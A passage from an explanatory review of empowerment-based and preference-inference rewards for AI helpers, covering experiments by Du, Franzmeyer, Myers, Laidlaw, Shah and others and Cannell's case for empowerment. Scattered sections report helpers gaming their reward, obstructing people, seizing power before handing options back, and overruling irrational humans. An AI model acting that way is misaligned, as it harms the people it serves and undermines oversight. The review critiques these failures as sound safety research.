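This is the Shannon entropy of S, in bits. It is high when the future state is hard to predict, and it never exceeds the logarithm of the discrete choice. Immediate choice is a simpler measure that covers only one step ahead. If every action leads to a different state, the next state has the same entropy as the person's next action, so the helper can use the action's entropy instead.

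If Ana is equally likely to go to any room she can reach, her entropic choice is 2 bits under WAIT, 3 under HOLD and 4 under BLOCK. Her payoffs of 2, 6 and 9 rise in the same order, so choice is a good proxy for her payoff here. But a helper that counts only her choice picks BLOCK, which shuts Ben in. Yang and colleagues measured this kind of harm to bystanders in their simulations.

Rewarding entropic choice can also work against Ana herself, because the measure depends on what she does as well as what she can do. Suppose her study is behind the door. While the door is shut, she wanders between four rooms at random and has 2 bits of choice. Once the helper holds it open, she goes to the study 90 per cent of the time and to one of the other seven rooms 10 per cent of the time. Her choice drops to 0.75 bits even though she can now reach the room she wanted, so the helper would earn more reward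 by letting the door shut.

All three measures depend on how the designer describes the states. If the state includes the position of every plate, a kitchen with a full cupboard may offer more choice than the rest of the house.

### Empowerment

Having many possible futures is no use to Ana if she can't influence which one comes about. Imagine a broken lift that takes her to one of eight rooms at random, whichever button she presses. Her entropic choice is 3 bits, but she controls nothing. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced a measure in 2005 that avoids this problem. They called it empowerment, and for a sequence A of n actions it is

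$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(A)} I(A;S), \qquad I(A;S) = H(S) - H(S\mid A)$$

Here H is entropy. The mutual information I(A; S) is the uncertainty about the outcome before we know the actions, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. In the broken lift, knowing which button Ana pressed leaves all 3 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. The maximum is taken over all the ways Ana could act, including ways she never would. Effective empowerment uses her actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum.

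When nothing happens by chance, her actions determine the outcome, so H(S | A) is zero. Effective empowerment then equals entropic choice, and empowerment equals the logarithm of discrete choice. The table gives the measures in bits, except for discrete choice, and treats going to a room as a single action.

| Situation | Discrete choice | Entropic choice | Effective empowerment | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
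| Eight open rooms, Ana equally likely to enter each | 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Eight open rooms, Ana enters her study 90% of the time | 8 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Broken lift to one of eight rooms | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Empowerment gives the most sensible answer in all three rows, but it is the hardest to compute because the helper needs to know every action available to the person and have a simulator to try them in. Franzmeyer and colleagues prefer the choice measures because a helper can estimate them by watching the person.

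### First tests with helpers

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) report in *AvE* what they believe is the first successful use of the idea with real people. They added the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to any reward the task already had. They also tested the method in a simple grid world, where the helper could move heavy blocks that hemmed in a simulated person. With the empowerment helper, the person reached the goal in every trial. A helper that guessed the goal from the person's movements was just as successful, and faster, when it had only two candidate goals and one of them was right. When every square was a candidate, it succeeded in only half the trials that began in the centre of the grid. Sometimes it put a block on the goal, and the person could then only wait next to it, which gave the helper no further evidence.

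Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site, while a program could override their controls. Calculating empowerment would have been too slow, so the program simulated ten random sequences of actions from the current state and used the spread of the final positions. Players landed 33 per cent of the time when the program's reward included this spread and 17 per cent when it did not. They also rated their own control somewhat higher when it was included, though the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

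The program's reward also included points for landing at the right site, even though the program was not given the site's location. The result therefore supports adding empowerment to a task reward, but not replacing the task reward with it. When Du and colleagues gave the empowerment term too much weight, the program kept the craft hovering and prevented the player from landing, because a craft can go almost anywhere while it is in the air but not once it has landed.

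Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a helper without any task reward. They first trained another program, the leader, to collect apples or avoid capture, and froze its policy. They then trained the helper to give the leader more choice. In their grid worlds, the helper recorded how often each state followed another and used these frequencies to predict where the leader could get to. Since the helper's position is part of the state, the helper could have scored well just by moving about. To prevent this, they calculated how much choice the leader had with the helper's actions held fixed.

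In the door test, the leader had to reach an apple on the far side of a door that stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. In the dead-end test, the door was always open, the apple was at the end of a corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. Franzmeyer and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the helper looked when measuring the leader's choice (1, 3 or 12) and how much it discounted later choice (γ of 0.1 or 0.7).

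Helpers with a long horizon and a high discount factor passed both tests. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, the helper never learned to open the door. With a short horizon and a high discount factor, it stood at the mouth of the corridor and kept the leader away from the apple. A leader in a dead end can reach few squares in a few steps, so its measured choice is low. A horizon of 12 steps, which covers the whole grid, gives the leader time to walk back out, so the corridor no longer appears to limit its choice. The method of Du and colleagues was more sensitive to the horizon in the same tests. Its helper opened the door with horizons of two to five steps and left the corridor clear with horizons of one or two, so it passed both tests only with a two-step horizon.

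A helper rewarded whenever the leader got the apple succeeded every time. The choice helper can match it only if the designer picks the right horizon. Franzmeyer and colleagues could tell which settings worked because they knew where the apple was. A designer who doesn't know what Ana wants can't check the settings this way.

For larger environments they switched to immediate choice. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple at the same time to eat it. With a cooperative partner, the leader's immediate choice averaged 55 per cent of its maximum and its reward averaged 94 per cent. With a partner that moved at random, the averages were 19 per cent and 4 per cent. A helper trained on immediate choice fed the leader about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward.

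In a game of tag, three helpers protected the leader from three pursuers. The pursuers caught the leader less often when the helpers were trained to increase its choice than when they were trained to increase its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the reward changes only when a pursuer catches the leader, whereas choice changes at every step and gives the helpers more to learn from. On that explanation, choice is easier to learn from but doesn't represent what the leader wants any better than reward does.

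In a third test, which involved no movement, the helper handed out three kinds of resource to two consumers, each of which could use only two kinds. Their attempts to consume a resource failed 34 per cent of the time when the helper acted at random, 8 per cent when it knew their rewards, and 7 to 8 per cent when it maximised their choice.

In the foraging and tag games, however, Franzmeyer and colleagues computed the leader's choice from the leader's policy, rather than having the helpers estimate it by watching. This is possible when the leader is a program. With Ana, the helper would have to estimate her policy, and errors in the estimate would cause errors in its reward.

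### Learning effective empowerment from experience

Counting transitions or simulating random actions becomes impractical when the state is a camera image. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks to estimate effective empowerment, the mutual information between what the person does now and the state some random number of steps later. The number of steps averages about ten when γ = 0.9. The helper maximises the discounted total of effective empowerment, so it has a reason to act now to give the person more influence later.

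The method uses three networks, each of which turns its input into a vector. The first, φ, takes the current state, the helper's action and the person's action. The second, φ′, takes the same input without the person's action. The third, ψ, takes a later state g. The networks train on batches of recorded moments, each paired with a state that came afterwards. Training raises the inner product of the vectors when a moment and a later state belong together and lowers it when they come from different recordings, a technique called contrastive learning. After enough training, the inner products approach

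$$\phi^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{C_1\,P(g)}, \qquad \phi'^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R)}{C_2\,P(g)}$$

where $a_R$ is the helper's action, $a_H$ is the person's action, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Subtracting one from the other removes P(g), the overall probability of the later state, and leaves the helper's reward:

$$r = (\phi-\phi')^{\top}\psi(g) = \log\frac{P(g\mid s,a_R,a_H)}{P(g\mid s,a_R)} + \text{constant}$$

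The reward is high when the person's action makes the later state much easier to predict. Suppose the helper holds the door and Ana is equally likely to go to any of eight rooms. She sets off for her study and gets there. The probability of that outcome was 1 given her action and 1/8 without knowing it. Leaving out the constant, the reward is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. In the broken lift both probabilities are 1/8, so the reward is zero. Averaged over many moments, the reward equals the mutual information plus the constant, which doesn't change the best policy. The helper learns to maximise the reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm while the networks keep training on new experience.

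Myers and colleagues first tested the method in the grid world with movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually did about as well as Du and colleagues' method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than a helper that moved at random. They then tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together, using a program trained to imitate human play in place of the person.

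| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Reward inferred from behaviour | Du and colleagues' method | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The empowerment helper had the best score in every kitchen. It beat the random helper by between 21 and 40 per cent. This is a fairer measure of its success than its much larger lead over some of the trained helpers, none of which clearly beat random play. No real people took part. The helper must also see the person's actions, and Myers and colleagues warn that it could hack its reward if it could restrict what it observes.

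### What the theorem guarantees

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between effective empowerment and how well people do. They assume that a person takes better actions more often, with a number β for how strongly the person favours them. Let J be the person's expected return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over all the goals the person might have. Then, if γ is close enough to 1,

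$$J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

where 𝓔 is the discounted total of effective empowerment and e is about 2.718. If β is 5.4 and 𝓔 is 0.25, J is at least 0.25. If the helper raises 𝓔 to 0.64, J is at least 0.4.

The reward can fall even when its floor rises, and in this example J could drop from 0.7 to 0.5. The floor also applies to the average over goals, so a person with an unusual goal could do badly even if the average is high.

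The proof assumes that goals are spread evenly over the states. For the house, this means Ana is as likely to want to spend her time in the boiler room as in the kitchen. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for uneven goals if the designer adds a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want. But the designer would then need to know which states those are, and the method was attractive because it didn't require that knowledge.

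A second assumption is that the person can eventually reach every state. The proof relies on this to show that the person's starting state stops mattering in the long run. The assumption holds in a game that resets after every round, but not in a house where Ana can fall down the stairs and be permanently injured. A helper most needs to avoid mistakes with permanent effects like this.

The requirement that γ be close to 1 causes another problem. According to the proof, once γ is large enough and the person's goal is fixed, the distant future no longer depends on what the person does now. Empowerment remains in the formula because an action gives evidence about the goal, which helps to predict where the person will end up. This differs from the influence that a helper increases by opening a door. The experiments used γ = 0.9, so their results are better evidence for the method than the theorem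 is.

### Completing only the predictable text

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to assistants that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much, and a programmer who accepts a long block then has to fix whatever the assistant guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted the assistant to write the obvious part and stop when the programmer had a decision to make.

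The training data consists of finished programs. The method cuts each program at a random point, and a language model calculates the probability of the text that follows. The method then selects the longest continuation whose tokens (words or parts of words) have a combined probability above a threshold of 2^−η. The assistant learns to produce that continuation and stop, without anyone rating its suggestions. With η = 4, the threshold is 1/16. If every token had a probability of 0.9, the continuation would run for 26 tokens, but a single token with a probability of 0.05 would end it at once.

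In the human study, 18 people each worked on one of two Python problems. They spent 15 minutes with this assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version of the same model that was limited to 20 tokens at a time. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which was which.

| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 14 | 4 |
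| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 11 | 7 |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

The difference in relevance was not statistically significant. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant.

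The simulated tests were larger. A bigger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. It could accept or reject each suggestion before adding up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows the share of problems solved, next to the best result from any other assistant. The other assistants included untrained models and models trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

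| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Predictable text only | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |

The standard errors are mostly between one and two percentage points, so the method clearly helped in five of the six pairings. In their summary, Ellis and colleagues report an average gain of 192 per cent over a fine-tuned assistant, but that is close to the largest single gain, a rise from 9.7 to 28.2 per cent.

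The method is only loosely linked to empowerment. Ellis and colleagues start from the effective empowerment of the next token the programmer writes, meaning how much that token reveals about the rest of the program. This can never exceed the token's entropy, which they estimate from the probability a language model assigns to the one token the programmer actually wrote. If a token is easy to predict, writing it gives the programmer little influence, so the assistant can safely take it over. But a token that is hard to predict doesn't necessarily give the programmer much influence. A variable's name, for example, may be very hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The method also never measures how much influence the programmer has after accepting a suggestion.

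The assistant could be described more simply as one that stops when it is unsure. The experiments can't show that the theory of empowerment adds anything to that rule, because none of the alternatives used a different rule based on confidence. The threshold also differed greatly between experiments. A continuation needed a probability of about 80 per cent in the simulations but only about 6 per cent in the human study, where Ellis and colleagues chose the setting after a pilot.

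The participants' preferences don't settle the matter either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of how people use AI assistants, found that users gave higher ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them. Acceptance rates aren't a better guide. In the simulations with the Llama programmer and the Llama assistant, the programmer accepted 54 per cent of suggestions from the untrained assistant limited to ten tokens and solved 16 per cent of the problems. With the trained assistant, it accepted 32 per cent of suggestions and solved 28 per cent of the problems.

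### The case for empowerment alone

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell makes the boldest claim for this kind of reward, that an AI would not need a detailed model of human values to be safe. In his words, "It simply needs to empower us." He argues that evolution could not make people plan directly for reproduction decades ahead, so it made them seek what helps with nearly everything, and that curiosity, social status and much of what people find fun derive from this. He adds that the values furthest from empowerment are also the most likely to change over time, so building today's version of them into an AI could be disastrous.

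Cannell also responds to the worry that optimising any proxy hard enough will go wrong. He argues that, over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost all goals start by gaining knowledge, health and wealth. A helper that maximises a person's empowerment follows that common path, whatever the person's goal is.

People gather options in order to use them, and using them often means giving some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child. The parents will have far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, so an assistant that maximised their options would have a reason to discourage them. The hovering spacecraft is an example of the same problem on a small scale. Cannell replies that Lunar Lander is too short a game to be a fair test. If the craft had limited fuel and its crew had years of work ahead of them, landing safely would keep the most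 options open. That is a good reply for landing, which is a means to something else, but it doesn't resolve the family's case, because parents want a child for the child's own sake.

Cannell largely accepts the consequence for children. He writes that an AI seeking to empower a small, fixed set of people "may seek to end reproduction", and doubts that people who had uploaded their minds to computers would need it. Readers who want children will probably see this as a reason to reject the reward. When commenters objected that such an AI would want them to save money and never spend it, he agreed that pure empowerment always favours long-term options, and suggested using learned human values for the short term. But having a child is one of the longest commitments a person can make. If learned values have to cover decisions like that, then his "almost" leaves out much of what people care about.

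Another commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box that encrypts everything the person does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The person has enormous influence but cannot bring about any particular outcome. The equivalent in Ana's house is a keypad with 16 unlabelled buttons, each opening a different room. Her empowerment is 4 bits, even if she doesn't know which button opens the kitchen. Cannell himself raises the related problem that some sequence of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. A simple measure of empowerment counts that money as yours, although you could never find the sequence.

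Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that deals with such cases. For each goal g that a person might have, let C_g be the probability that the person would achieve it, reduced for delay and based on a model of how the person really behaves. The person's power is then

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, which gives more credit for one reliable option than for two that work half the time. Suppose Ana can find four of the 16 rooms for certain but gets lost half the time on the way to the other twelve. Ignoring delay, the sum is 4 + 12 × 0.25 = 7, and her power is 2.8 bits instead of 4. With the unlabelled keypad, her power is close to zero. They also combine the measure across many people. The measure requires a list of possible goals and a model of what Ana would do under each, which is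 much more than counting open doors requires. The work is theoretical so far, and they leave the experiments to a companion paper. As with the simpler measures, a decision to give up options would still lower the score.

A helper with any of these rewards also has a reason to gain power for itself first, because it can give Ana more options if it controls more doors, money or computers. Cannell concedes that an altruistic AI would begin by seeking power, as a selfish one would, and that people would find it very difficult to tell the two apart by what the AIs say and do. He suggests examining the AI's internal workings and testing it in simulated worlds. In his view, an altruistic AI would eventually hand its power to people, because people who control the AI have more power than people who don't.

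The discount factor determines how long the helper will leave Ana with fewer options in order to give her more later. Suppose the helper can hold Ana's door from now on, which gives her 3 bits at every step, or leave her at 2 bits for k steps while it takes control of every lock in the house, then give her 4 bits from then on. The first plan is worth 3/(1 − γ) and the second is worth (2 + 2γ^k)/(1 − γ), so the helper prefers to take control first whenever γ^k is more than one half. It will therefore keep Ana waiting for up to 6 steps with γ = 0.9, and up to 68 with γ = 0.99. Franzmeyer and colleagues needed a high discount factor and a long horizon to get the door open and the corridor clear, but these settings also make it worthwhile for the helper to spend longer gathering power. None of the experiments could have exposed this problem, because none gave the helper a way to gain power.

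## Inferring what people want from what they do

A helper that counts the rooms Ana can reach doesn't need information about which one she wants, but it counts her study and the boiler room equally. Preference inference is meant to account for which rooms matter to her. The helper watches what Ana does, estimates which reward would explain her behaviour, and works towards that reward.

### From behaviour to probabilities

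Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. In its Bayesian form, the helper starts with a set of candidate rewards θ and a prior probability for each. When Ana takes action a in state s, the helper updates the probabilities:

$$P(\theta \mid s, a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid s, \theta)$$

A candidate gains probability if it made her action likely. To calculate this, the helper needs a model of how a person with given wants behaves. A model in which Ana always takes the best action would be too strict, because one slip would rule out her true reward for good. Most researchers instead assume, as Myers and colleagues did, that she picks better actions more often:

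$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a;\theta)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a';\theta)}}$$

Q is the return she can expect after taking the action, and β is again how strongly she favours better actions. With β = 0 she acts at random. With β = 1, if staying in her room is worth 2.2 more to her than leaving, she stays 90 per cent of the time. Researchers call this Boltzmann rationality. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula to model people choosing between two clips.

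Economists developed the same formula separately, to predict how people would respond to policies that no government had tried. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares the two traditions. In the economists' version, people always choose what is best for them, and their choices look random only because the researcher can't see everything they see. If Ana walks to her door and turns back, a helper designed on the assumption that people make mistakes might urge her on, whereas one designed on the economists' assumption would allow for a reason it can't observe, such as a phone call.

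The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, without asking anyone to rate a route. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. But route choice is an easy case, because travellers make the same kind of choice repeatedly and usually know where they want to go.

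### Ana stays in her room

Suppose Ana's door is shut but unlocked, and she stays inside. The helper begins with three equally likely hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Probability that she stays | Probability after she stays | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is content | 0.9 | 0.47 | Leaving her alone |
| She wants to come out but thinks the door is locked | 0.9 | 0.47 | Showing her that it opens |
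| She wants to come out and knows the door is unlocked | 0.1 | 0.05 | Nothing, as she will soon come out |

Each hypothesis's updated probability is the chance of staying under that hypothesis divided by 1.9, the sum of all three chances. If Ana stays ten times in a row, the probability of the last hypothesis falls almost to zero and the other two rise to about 0.5 each. Those two hypotheses call for opposite kinds of help but predict the same behaviour, so the helper can't tell them apart however long it watches her stay.

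### Paying the helper with Ana's reward

A helper that only watches cannot break this tie. In an assistance game, Ana and the helper are two players who receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, Ana's action a_H, the helper's action a_R and Ana's goal θ. Only Ana knows θ, but the helper's reward depends on it, so the helper benefits from finding out what it is.

Suppose opening the door gives Ana a reward of 4 if she wants to come out and −2 if she wants to be left alone. If the two are equally likely, opening it without asking has an expected reward of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the helper asks first, it opens the door only when she wants it to. If the interruption reduces her reward by 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 = 1.5. The helper will therefore ask, even without a rule telling it to. If the interruption reduced her reward by more than 1, the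 helper would open the door without asking.

In an assistance game with Ana, the helper does not take Ben's interests into account. Even if it inferred Ana's payoffs perfectly, it would block Ben's door, because that gives her the highest payoff.

Assistance games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan while uncertain about both the person's goal and their next move. Earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. It is set in a version of Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Both players gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

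A standard learning algorithm produced an assistant that built none of the house. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to do very little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous because such an assistant may gain by stopping the person from building. Their method trains a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next action, then uses those predictions to search through possible moves. With this method, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 200 to 158.

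The assistant also needs a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight simulated builders with the recordings. Two of the eight simply learned to maximise the reward, one of them in a way that approximates Boltzmann rationality. Both predicted people's actions badly. They completed at least 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, compared with 42 per cent for real people. The builder that Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitated the recordings and added some planning, and it completed 44 per cent. They then compared several kinds of assistant, each working with this builder:

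| Assistant | Builder's actions | Share of house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the builder will do next | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. After a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, this assistant could work out the mistake and remove the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, partly because a rater would struggle to judge an action as small as a single step to the left. The study therefore doesn't show that assistance games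 work better than training on ratings.

They argue that assistance games remove a reason to deceive, because an assistant that only appears to have finished the house gets no reward for it. This is true in training, where the computer has the plan and can count the correct blocks, but no such plan exists for Ana's life. A designer would have to write down a range of things she might want and a way to score each one, and the helper would act on its best guess. Nobody rated the Minecraft assistant during training, so its reward used no human labels. Participants did correct it during play, but it used the corrections to work out the plan of one house.

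Later work studies the person's side of the game more closely. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that there is a limit to how well standard inference can do when an action serves several goals equally well. A person who acts in order to be understood can overcome this limit, in some games within a single step. Ana could do this by putting on her coat before she sits down again. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) presents efficient methods for both players to learn near-optimal policies over repeated games. Both approaches need the person to adapt to the assistant, which is hard for somebody who is ill or confused.

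### Evidence in the state of a room

A helper can learn something about people before it has seen them do anything. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, observe that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in a busy room, the people who use the room have probably taken care to avoid it. Suppose Ana has crossed the room 20 times, and a careless person would break the vase on one crossing in ten. The vase would almost certainly survive if Ana were careful, but if she were careless, the probability of its surviving would be 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A helper that starts from even odds and sees the vase intact can therefore be about 89 per cent sure that she cares about it.

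The full method adds up the probabilities of every history that could have led to the present state s₀:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the reward θ that maximizes this total, assuming the person was Boltzmann-rational. Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the robot's instructions left out something that mattered. They compared it with a robot that followed the instructions literally and one that was penalized for changing anything.

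| What the robot should do | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase in its path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep the train supplied with batteries | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |

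The robot with the penalty broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in one place. In the battery test, one battery was missing and the train was running. The robot using the inference method inferred from this that the person wanted the train to run, so it used the other battery.

The distant vase was intact only because the person never went near it, so the robot couldn't infer from its condition what the person wanted. When the robot didn't know where the person had started, it also considered routes that passed the vase, and then avoided breaking it. The method can also miss things that people need but never had to arrange, such as oxygen in the air, an example given by Shah and colleagues.

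Their robot was told how its world worked and which features of it might matter. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) had the computer learn the features from experience and simulate backwards from the present state. They tested this on simulated bodies, using snapshots of an agent trained on the true reward. With ten snapshots of a running cheetah, their method scored 6,917 points, compared with 13,236 for the original agent. For running backwards it scored 7,917, but a simpler method that rewarded similarity to the snapshots scored 12,829. The full method was more useful for a harder skill, balancing on the front leg, which it reproduced fairly well from a single snapshot and far better than the simpler method did.

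Lindner and colleagues accept that the state of a room can't replace other evidence of what people want. A messy room may only mean that its owner is too busy to tidy it. They also assume that one person produced the state. In a shared house, an open window may reflect what one resident wants, what another wants or only who touched it last.

### What agents learn about the people around them

An agent may also learn what people want because it needs to know this to achieve its own goals. Wichers (2020), in *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences*, trained agents to collect apples next to a simulated human. If an agent took too many, the human became angry and started taking them back. The agent could scare the human off with an electric fence, but running the fence reduced the agent's reward at every step, so the agent did best by switching it on only when the human was about to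 get angry.

Wichers then trained a small classifier to tell from the agent's internal activity whether the human was content. It scored 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that used the image of the scene scored 0.80. When the human's anger did not reduce the agent's reward, the classifier that used the agent's activity scored 0.79, no better than the one that used the image. The agents had therefore learned the human's preferences because their own reward depended on them.

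Wichers proposed turning such a classifier into a new reward and repeating the process, but did not train an agent on that reward. The agents in the experiment used what they knew about the human only to time an electric shock. The classifier needed 50 examples marked as content or not content, which the simulation could supply automatically, but in Ana's case a person would have to mark them. Designers can now draw on language models for a broader picture of human preferences.

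### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Ana's case is an example of a general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. They assume that the helper has the person's complete policy, π = p(R), but doesn't observe R or p. It can therefore predict what Ana would do in every situation, and they ask whether it can also work out R.

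Without further assumptions, it can't. Any reward is compatible with π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Since p and R together generate π, no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. But a program can turn π into any of these absurd explanations with a few extra instructions:

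| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana wants nothing | Always 0 | Produces π regardless of the reward |
| Ana wants to do exactly what she does | 1 for the action in π, otherwise 0 | Picks the highest immediate reward |
| Ana wants to avoid everything she does | −1 for the action in π, otherwise 0 | Picks the lowest immediate reward |

All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation. The same trick works on the correct explanation. If we reverse the sign of Ana's true reward and have the planner reverse it back, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer. A preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person who pursues her goals from one who wants the opposite and always acts against what she wants.

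Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must include detailed facts about human bias. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results also depend on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the correct explanation is very short. The problem of the reversed reward doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is more worrying because a helper that made this mistake would work against Ana.

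A helper can cause problems even if it infers Ana's reward correctly. If Ana makes mistakes, her choices earn less of her reward than the best choices would, so a helper that maximises her reward can increase it by overruling her or changing how she behaves. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot serving people's preferences as well as possible would "take control away from an irrational human". To prevent this, a designer would have to give some value to Ana making her own decisions, and their model doesn't include such a value.

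### Assumptions, new situations and questions

People routinely judge what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone. Researchers have tried to give machines similar assumptions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A program that models people as underestimating how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish on time. With the wrong model of bias, it might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. They tried to learn the bias from data, assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone can't rule out the opposite of the true reward,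 so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the program is given the true reward in some of the tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network they used to imitate human planning was so imprecise that its errors outweighed the gain. Supplying true rewards is also a form of labelling, because somebody has to specify what the person wanted in each of those tasks.

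Bias can even make inference easier. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person choosing a path near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whatever reward lies beyond it, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals what the optimist wants. To use this, the helper must know that the person is an optimist. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes the usual assumptions in another way, by allowing for people whose behaviour changes as they learn what works.

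Another response is to observe people in more varied situations. The helper could tell Ana that her door is unlocked. Suppose she believes it, and so comes out with a probability of 0.9 if she wants to and 0.1 if she is content to stay. If she comes out, the probability that she wanted to come out rises from 0.53 to 0.91. If she stays, the probability that she is content rises to 0.89. This requires no human ratings, and the information is useful to Ana anyway. But the calculation assumes that she acts sensibly once she knows the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann's helper already knows what she would do in every situation, so it would learn nothing more about what she wants from new situations without such an assumption.

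The helper could also ask the person what they want. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that infers a person's goal from both what they do and what they say. If the person is making pasta and several dishes are still possible, the robot may ask whether the sauce should be red or white. It asks only when the information it expects to gain outweighs the interruption. It made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model assistants that must decide when to ask. The simulated users in its tests differ from the assistant's model of a user, which makes the tests more realistic.

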